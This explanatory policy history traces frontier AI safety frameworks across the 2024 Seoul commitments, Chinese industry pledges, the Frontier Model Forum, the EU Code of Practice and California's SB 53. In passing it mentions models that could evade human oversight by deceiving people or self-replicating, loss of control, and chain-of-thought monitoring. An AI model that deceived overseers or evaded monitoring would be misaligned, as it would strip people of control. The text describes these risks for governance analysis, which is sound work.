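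The two explanations are also hard to separate because the UK Government's guide probably passed on the companies' own ideas. Anthropic had warned of overshooting a threshold and proposed a buffer to prevent it. Five weeks later, the government recommended lower "buffer thresholds" to guard against overshooting, and Google DeepMind then planned a safety buffer too. Google DeepMind may therefore have followed Anthropic and METR indirectly, by adopting the government's approach. The case for imitation is stronger for OpenAI because the details it borrowed are more specific.

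Anthropic wanted rivals to follow. In its reply to the British government, it said it hoped that wide adoption would create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls for risk governance that is "exportable". This aim gives Anthropic a reason to see its own influence in whatever its rivals publish next, and claiming influence also helps to justify its strategy. Anthropic knows when it published and what it hoped for, but it cannot infer from that what OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have written otherwise. Dated drafts or testimony from people who worked on the rival frameworks would be much better evidence. OpenAI's acknowledgement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own account because a company gains little by crediting others, but it supports only the claim that responsible scaling policies influenced OpenAI,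 and it links to METR rather than Anthropic.

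## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its safety framework, sixteen companies each promised to publish one. They made the promise to the British and South Korean governments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with a deadline of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had a framework. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China.

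### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, restates all eight White House commitments in a single sentence as "current best practices". It then sets out eight new commitments under three outcomes. The first five concern managing risk, the sixth accountability, and the last two transparency. The companies promised to:

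1. assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has reached them;
3. explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that threshold;
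5. keep improving their ability to do all this, taking account of emerging standards and science;
6. assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the first five commitments;
7. publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
8. explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

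Commitments 2 to 4 required all signatories to adopt the structure that the first three frameworks shared. After Seoul, each signatory had to publish a document explaining how it would respond to a dangerous test result, which the White House commitments had not required.

Unlike Google DeepMind's framework, commitment 4 offered no alternative such as "additional protocols" when safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, so it was stricter in that respect.

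The text uses "threshold" in two ways, which affects what a company has to measure. In commitment 2, a threshold is the point at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and a capability threshold fits this definition. Commitment 4 requires the risk that remains after safeguards to stay below the threshold, which a capability threshold alone can't establish. For example, the invented model Harrow-4 triples a novice's chances of success when testers remove its refusals, and no filter changes that underlying capability. To apply commitment 4, Harrow also needs a limit on the remaining risk, such as its rule that attackers may get past the safeguards in no more than one attempt in a hundred.

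A note to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Most companies chose capabilities. Setting a limit on the remaining risk is harder, and METR (2025) noted in March 2025 that there was still no consensus on what level is acceptable.

### What the text left to each company

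The signatories agreed to address "severe risks" without defining or listing them, whereas the White House commitments had named areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Signatories were therefore free to choose which risks to cover, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, used that freedom. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns in a statement printed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code as threat models in Cohere's later framework, but not biological or chemical weapons.

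Each company also set its own thresholds. It was supposed to explain how it had chosen them, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Harrow could set its limit at one successful attack in a hundred and a rival could set one in five, and both would comply if they explained their choices.

Commitment 4 also lets a company continue developing and deploying a model if the company itself assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The words "if at all" in commitment 8 mean that a company could comply by stating that no outsider takes part in its assessments. The text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment and creates no body to check compliance.

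The commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to assess, as it could under the first White House text, but it had still promised to publish a framework.

The commitments also allow the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided the companies give their reasons publicly. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise if it explains why. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some cited competitors' actions, which the Seoul text does not mention as a reason for continuing.

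### Who published a framework

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that four more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR tracked what each signatory published and counted twelve frameworks in December 2025.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
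|---|---|---|
| Framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a plan for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI models that run on phones and similar products. METR described both as "similar documents" in March 2025 but did not count either among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to keep the promise.

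Not all of the twelve companies published on time, and some of the documents that did appear on time were incomplete. On 19 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit, the watchdog The Midas Project reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully met their commitments. Its announcement, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. NVIDIA was the last of the twelve to publish. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that had not published a policy.

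Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework. It gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and told it to publish a full one. The institute did not grade 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM or Samsung in its index, so METR's record is the better source on those six.

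Many of the published frameworks were also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, so most of the companies could have improved their frameworks considerably by copying from others.

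### The Chinese commitments

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. All three Chinese companies on METR's list of Seoul signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) also signed the domestic commitments.

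AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the six commitments in English. The companies promised to appoint a safety leader and team, have red teams test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose their models' capabilities and limitations, and research frontier risks. They also promised to take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models, which the Seoul commitments do not address separately.

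Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two agreements, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese one. He thinks a domestic version was useful because ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy in Chinese policy. He cites a precedent from 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at the Bletchley summit.

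The Chinese text lacks the features that make the Seoul commitments relevant to safety frameworks. Companies would define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not tie these to severe harm or to any decision about a model. It contains no halting condition and no promise to publish a framework. It prioritizes testing a model's reliability in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. Singer suggests red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to show it would not overregulate AI.

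An updated version followed in July 2025. The security news site Secrss (2025) reports that it added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and that the organisers planned to follow it up through disclosure and testing. Zhang and colleagues quote a new promise to better assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which they read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not sign the update, though that alone did not cancel its earlier signature.

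None of the seventeen companies is among METR's twelve publishers, and the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework in June 2026. The closest Chinese equivalent came from a non-profit, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with the social enterprise Concordia AI to publish a framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" give early warning, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk and can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to seven risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and uncontrolled AI R&D. The laboratory had signed neither the Seoul nor the December commitments, so it did not publish its framework to fulfil either of them.

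Chinese developers may do more safety work than they disclose. Chow reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that DeepSeek had tested its models internally, citing one person familiar with the matter. Zhang and colleagues say the tests covered self-replication and cyberattacks, and cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad noted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that Zhipu had staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model. Companies stage releases for many reasons, and without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a test result was one of Zhipu's.

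China's existing rules may also give companies less reason to publish their own limits, because they already answer to a regulator. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues point out that such rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, so they do not replace tests for catastrophic risk.

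### The governments' promise on thresholds

Also in Seoul, on 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due for discussion before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

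The governments were more specific than the companies about what could pose a severe risk. They named models that meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also named models that can evade human oversight by manipulating and deceiving people or by copying themselves and adapting. They had yet to decide how much help is meaningful and how capable of evasion a model would have to be.

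The commitments did not lead to common thresholds. A month after the Paris summit, METR remarked that there was no consensus on acceptable risk. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025, let each developer set its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues were still looking for common numerical floors in 2026.

The failure also weakened the companies' commitments. Under Commitment 2, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements that its home government is party to. Shared thresholds would have given companies a specific standard to meet. Without them, the clause can cover only agreements such as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which do not specify how capable an AI model may be.

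### What the commitments caused

Neither Anthropic's example nor the British government's request in 2023 led Amazon, Meta or Microsoft to publish a detailed framework, but all three published one after signing the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline. Models were also becoming more capable and the EU was preparing its Code of Practice, but the most direct explanation is that the companies had publicly promised a particular document by a particular date. The same promise did not lead Inflection, which had also received the British request, to publish a framework.

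All twelve companies that METR counts as having published a framework signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed but have not published one, which weakens the evidence that signing matters. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no framework either, so signing made no visible difference among these five Chinese developers. The companies that published may also have signed because they already intended to write a framework, in which case the agreement mainly gave them a deadline.

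The Seoul commitments appear to have done more to get companies to publish frameworks than to shape what those frameworks contain. METR looked for nine elements in each framework and found all nine in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The nine companies that published later average just under seven, ranging from all nine at Meta, Microsoft and G42 to four at Cohere. The signatories' most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, yet only six of the nine later frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and only five contain conditions for halting development. This suggests that some companies did not write their frameworks to match the Seoul text.

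Elicitation helps to distinguish the effect of the Seoul commitments from imitation of earlier frameworks. The Seoul text never mentions elicitation, but the first three frameworks include it, and so do four of the nine later ones, those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42. These four companies must have got the idea elsewhere, whether from the earlier frameworks, METR or their own testing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they had regular contact with the companies that wrote the first frameworks.

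## The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote their safety frameworks as members of the Frontier Model Forum, which develops common practices for frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, a day before the Seoul commitments. Those commitments left each company to decide which risks to cover and where to set its thresholds, and six of the signatories worked on those questions together in the Forum.

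### Members, money and powers

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar non-profits. According to its *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and members' fees fund it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of members' representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one from each company, and at least four of them work in policy or public affairs. In their founding statement, *Our purpose*, the companies planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's later description of its governance doesn't mention one.

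The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member. That is enough for meetings, papers and a small staff, but probably not for independent tests of the members' models. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. One of the fund's grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which developers and regulators can use to test models.

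The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance safety science, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It has no mandate to inspect members or block their releases, but it can set conditions for joining. As of September 2024, the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a company to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. These criteria make it harder to tell how membership changes a company, because the Forum admits only companies that already resemble its members in some ways.

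Members must also be able to build or deploy frontier models, which the Forum defines as general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify while trailing the newest models. But the Forum still had only six members when Meserole (2026) testified to Congress in June 2026. Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had published frameworks but were not members, and neither were Mistral and the Chinese developers.

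### From common parts to common tests

Specialists from the member companies meet with outside experts, and the Forum publishes what they agree on in issue briefs and longer technical reports. In November 2024, the Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* set out five parts a framework should have: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, applying safeguards, and governing the whole process. The Forum presented these as a "preliminary consensus among member firms", although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not yet published frameworks.

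The Forum drew the five parts from the Seoul commitments, members' existing frameworks and expert advice, and it matched each part to a Seoul commitment in footnotes. It went further than the Seoul text on one point, recommending that every framework cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible addition but found no broad consensus on which other risks to include.

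A month later, the Forum proposed a common vocabulary for testing in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. One type of test uses elicitation to measure the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and all six members had one by April. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could therefore plausibly have picked up elicitation from the Forum's discussions. The framework of G42, which is not a member, also includes elicitation, so those discussions cannot be the only route, but G42 could have read the published brief.

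The Forum then took up the choice of threshold. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it compared four kinds:

- a compute threshold limits the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger;
- a risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for each hour of flight;
- a capability threshold names an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards;
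- an outcome-based threshold names a disaster and the scenarios in which a model could help bring it about.

Most developers had settled on capability thresholds. The Forum defended them as a compromise, because abilities indicate danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk. AI developers have nothing comparable to the long records of aircraft failures that aviation regulators use to estimate the risk of a crash.

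Two developers with the same threshold can still reach different conclusions if they test for it differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts members' methods into three types, which a developer can use in order of increasing effort. In a relative assessment, the developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on benchmarks, such as those for biology, than a model already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer can test for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. If the model removes every identified bottleneck, the developer can simulate much of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it.

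A relative assessment has the same weakness as G42's rule about other companies' models, and a bottleneck test depends on experts identifying the right obstacle. The simulation avoids both problems but takes much more time and money, so developers will probably use it least.

The series continued with a report on risk taxonomy and thresholds on 18 June 2025 and one on safeguards, *Frontier Mitigations*, on 30 June. In August, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) described several uses of outside assessors, including checking a developer's safety claims by methods the developer did not use. The fifth report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, followed in February 2026 and was the first in the series to cover a single area of risk.

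### Agreement on a biological threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief outside that series, provides the best evidence that members' frameworks are alike in content. The Forum compared the six members' frameworks and found "slight variations" on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do. Harrow's invented threat model, in which a science graduate works alone, follows the same pattern.

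The members had not agreed on how much help is significant. According to the Forum, all the thresholds describe the necessary uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer must decide what that means. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the two Meta scenarios quoted in the brief use none of those words. The members also had not settled which baseline to use, or which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. They fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to unskilled attackers. Several members also had thresholds for help to trained scientists, but others did not.

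The brief records thresholds that the companies had already published, so it cannot have made them similar, though the meetings behind it might have. The Forum's biology group had been bringing members' specialists together, and its first paper on biological testing appeared in December 2024, before half the members had published frameworks. But the companies could have arrived at the novice threshold without the Forum, since Anthropic's first framework already compared a model's help with what people could get from search engines and textbooks.

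### From a broad danger to a threshold

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum explained how members decide which dangers belong in a framework. It considers frameworks especially useful for dangers with four features:

1. The model adds to the risk from existing tools, such as search engines.
2. The harm could be severe and widespread.
3. There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
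4. The harm could happen at once or be impossible to reverse, so a developer might have no time to react.

The Forum interprets "severe" economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, which falls between California's figure and those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks.

Analysts can start with a broad danger, such as the report's example of someone deploying a biological weapon, and ask how an AI system might help. They can also start with what models can do and ask how people might misuse it. Forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises help them narrow the danger down to a particular outcome and a particular kind of attacker. The Forum's two examples are people of low or moderate skill developing a known chemical weapon and highly skilled people developing a new biological one. The analysts then write the threat model, a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker's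 tasks, the AI model's useful abilities and any other tools involved.

The developer next identifies abilities essential to the scenario. The Forum takes its example from Meta, which names "PhD level proficiency in biology" for a scenario involving biological weapons. A model with that ability has crossed what the Forum calls an enabling capability threshold, and the developer should consider stronger safeguards.

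A capability threshold makes sense only for the attacker in its threat model. PhD-level proficiency could greatly improve a novice's chances, but the highly skilled people in the Forum's other scenario already have it. A developer worried about them would need to look for a different ability, such as designing a pathogen that experts could not design alone. Two frameworks that name the same ability but assume different attackers are therefore only partly alike.

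After adding safeguards, the developer applies another test to the remaining risk. The Forum calls this test an acceptable development or deployment threshold. For Meta, the result depends on whether it would release the model's weights or offer the model only as a closed service. The Forum's terms separate the two meanings that "threshold" had in the Seoul text.

The members had chosen different baselines for measuring risk, and the Forum did not settle which was best. Suppose developers add safeguards only when a model raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 10 per cent over the best models already available. Ten successive releases that each add 8 per cent would never trigger the rule, but together they would multiply the attacker's chance by

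1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2.

The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would prevent it, but a careful developer might then have to hold back a model while less careful rivals sold similar ones. The Forum suggested that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current standard in the field, and share enough information for others to know what that standard is. This would keep any one developer's safeguards from being weaker than the standard, but if most developers weakened their safeguards, the promise would require less.

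Developers took threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, where there is usually an enemy, so the Forum defines it as working out how "various threat actors might leverage frontier AI" to cause harm. Misalignment does not fit this definition well, because the harm may come from the model itself. Threat modelling can still include unintended harm, and the Forum listed "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers both misalignment and AI R&D automation, as an area of emerging consensus alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

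This was a change from November 2024, when the Forum had found no broad consensus beyond CBRN and cyber. But the new agreement meant only that every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas, so a framework could still leave out autonomous behaviour. The Forum also called the risks from autonomous behaviour "entirely novel" and said they had no established methods of assessment. This makes it hardest to demonstrate a credible path to harm for misalignment, and developers who apply the criteria strictly could exclude it for lack of evidence.

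### What members tell one another

In March 2025, twenty months after the first White House commitments, all six Forum members signed an agreement for sharing the kind of safety information those commitments covered. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent a year helping to define its scope. The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to.

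*FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share. They can report vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data. They can warn one another about threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and about who might be responsible. They can also report worrying capabilities, including model autonomy and help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The third kind bears most directly on safety frameworks, because one developer's discovery could lead the others to test for an ability they had not considered.

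The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The update gave no figures for how often members shared information, and no example of a member delaying or changing a release as a result. The exchange evidently works for known attacks, which every member wants to stop. It is less clear whether a company would tell its rivals that its model had shown a dangerous ability, especially shortly before a launch.

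If members build their filters from the same collection of shared jailbreaks, those filters could also all miss the same attacks. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might voluntarily brief a government on a new capability, a new threat model or early results from red-teaming. It argued that companies needed clearer legal frameworks and protections if they were to be encouraged to share such information.

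### What the Forum publishes about

On 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. The following counts group these 24 papers by the main subject of their titles.

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| General methods, such as thresholds, testing and incident reporting | 11 |
| Biological risks | 5 |
| Security of models and AI agents | 3 |
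| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 2 |
| CBRN and cyber risks together | 1 |
| Nuclear security | 1 |
| Misalignment | 1 |

Eight papers are about biological or cyber risks, and one, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), is about misalignment. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and overseers can read it for signs that the model is pursuing an aim it should not have. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) could arguably count as a second paper on misalignment, since security measures can also contain a misbehaving agent, but papers on biological or cyber risks would still outnumber those on misalignment four to one.

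The Frontier Model Forum is organised with the same emphasis. In April 2026 it listed workstreams on biology, cyber, nuclear risks, security and frameworks, but none on misalignment.

The count shows where the members have produced common public guidance, but it treats a short brief and a long report as equal and leaves out what the general papers contain. The June 2025 report, for example, discusses autonomous behaviour. The April report mentions that some developers test whether models can deceive people or undermine control, though it excludes methods for "determining alignment of models". The count also excludes members' own research, their private exchanges, and grants such as the AI Safety Fund's for identifying deceptive behaviour in AI systems, so a company could work hard on misalignment without that work appearing in the list.

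The imbalance could reflect members' priorities or the state of the evidence. The Forum could draw on decades of earlier research in biology and security. Researchers agree on fewer methods for misalignment, which makes common guidance harder to write. Either way, a developer using the Forum's papers to write a framework would find much more help with biological misuse than with misalignment.

### Members writing their own standards

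The companies that must follow the Forum's guidance also fund the Forum, sit on its board and help write the guidance. They have a reason to prefer thresholds that their next product will not cross, and words such as "significant" leave them free to decide when a product has crossed one. The Forum does not lobby, but it has published five responses to requests and draft guidance from the US government, and Meserole has testified to Congress. The members' shared view can therefore influence the rules that governments write for them.

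Critics make the same objection to industry self-policing in general. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation "not enough for AI" in September 2026, as three of the Forum's founders were planning a separate standards body. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that binding rules would make standards uniform and reduce the competitive pressure to neglect safety. The Forum can do little about that pressure because it has no power over members that depart from agreed practices or over companies outside it.

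After three years of work, the Forum had also produced little that outsiders recognised as a standard. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported in September 2026 that few industry standards existed for how companies test their models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that there was "no consensus among them". The Forum had been describing an emerging consensus since 2024. Both descriptions can be right, because members agreed on the parts of a framework and the general form of a biological threshold, but not on how much uplift would count or what baseline to measure it against.

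The Forum bases its case for its method largely on its members' knowledge, since they run the tests, see the attacks on their models, and hold details that would be dangerous to publish. In the introduction to its report series, it added that common methods would set clear expectations and let outsiders compare companies' safety claims. The Forum also consults outside experts and invites comments on its reports.

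These are good reasons for developers to help design the tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. Knowing how a model works does not entitle a company to make that choice for everyone else. The Forum accepts this in its June 2025 report, which calls for "inclusive public discourse" and input from many groups on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit. But without the shared thresholds that governments promised in Seoul, members have continued to set their own.

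## The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The Frontier Model Forum can recommend practices to its members but cannot enforce them. In 2025 the European Union and California gave safety frameworks legal force, although both let developers choose their own thresholds.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts wrote the code over nine months, taking comments from developers and civil society. Only its Safety and Security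 chapter deals with systemic risks, and the chapter's lead drafters expected it to apply to between five and fifteen companies.

### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The text of the chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN: a model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging;
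- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation: a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The chapter treats AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control. It has no separate heading for AI R&D automation.

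Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, which is the chapter's main protection against gaps in its fixed list. They must consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and take account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. Suppose a rival's model, running thousands of trading accounts, caused a crash in a commodity market. None of the four headings clearly covers this, but Harrow would have to consider whether Harrow-4 could do the same. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted.

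### Risk tiers under Measure 4.1

For each of the four fixed risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For risks the signatory identifies itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, shows what a measurable tier could look like, though the Code does not prescribe this tier or any other. A model reaches the draft's cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

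The rule about an unreached tier requires a developer to always have a threshold that its models have not yet reached. Once Harrow-4 has doubled a novice's chances, Harrow must define a higher level, describe the safeguards that level would need, and estimate when one of its models will reach it.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin accounts for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that people bypass. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The Seoul commitments contain a similar halting condition.

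As under the Seoul commitments, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but a signatory of the Code has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The AI Office can read the whole framework. The public may see much less, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

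The chapter also contains a stricter version of G42's rule about other companies' models. A signatory can skip some duties for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model, but only if it knows a lot about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Benchmark scores alone would not be enough. A reference model that went on the market before the Code appeared need not have passed the Code's assessment, so a signatory that wrongly believes an older model is safe could make the same mistake about newer ones.

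### Signatories and refusals

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July that xAI would sign only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", and that no Chinese companies had signed. Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks therefore accepted the safety chapter. The other five are Meta, Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA.

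Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show in some other way that they do. Because the Act also applies to Meta, which did not sign, comparing Meta with signatories is an imperfect way to measure the Code's effect.

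### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" and described its approach as very light-touch, relying on transparency.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A developer of such a model must publish a framework if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must publish a short report with each new model, but do not need a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

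1. using national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices";
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
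8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.

SB 53 does not require a halting condition. A company has to explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but the law does not prohibit the release if those safeguards are inadequate. SB 53 has stricter publication rules than the Code. A company must post its framework on its website and explain any redactions. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

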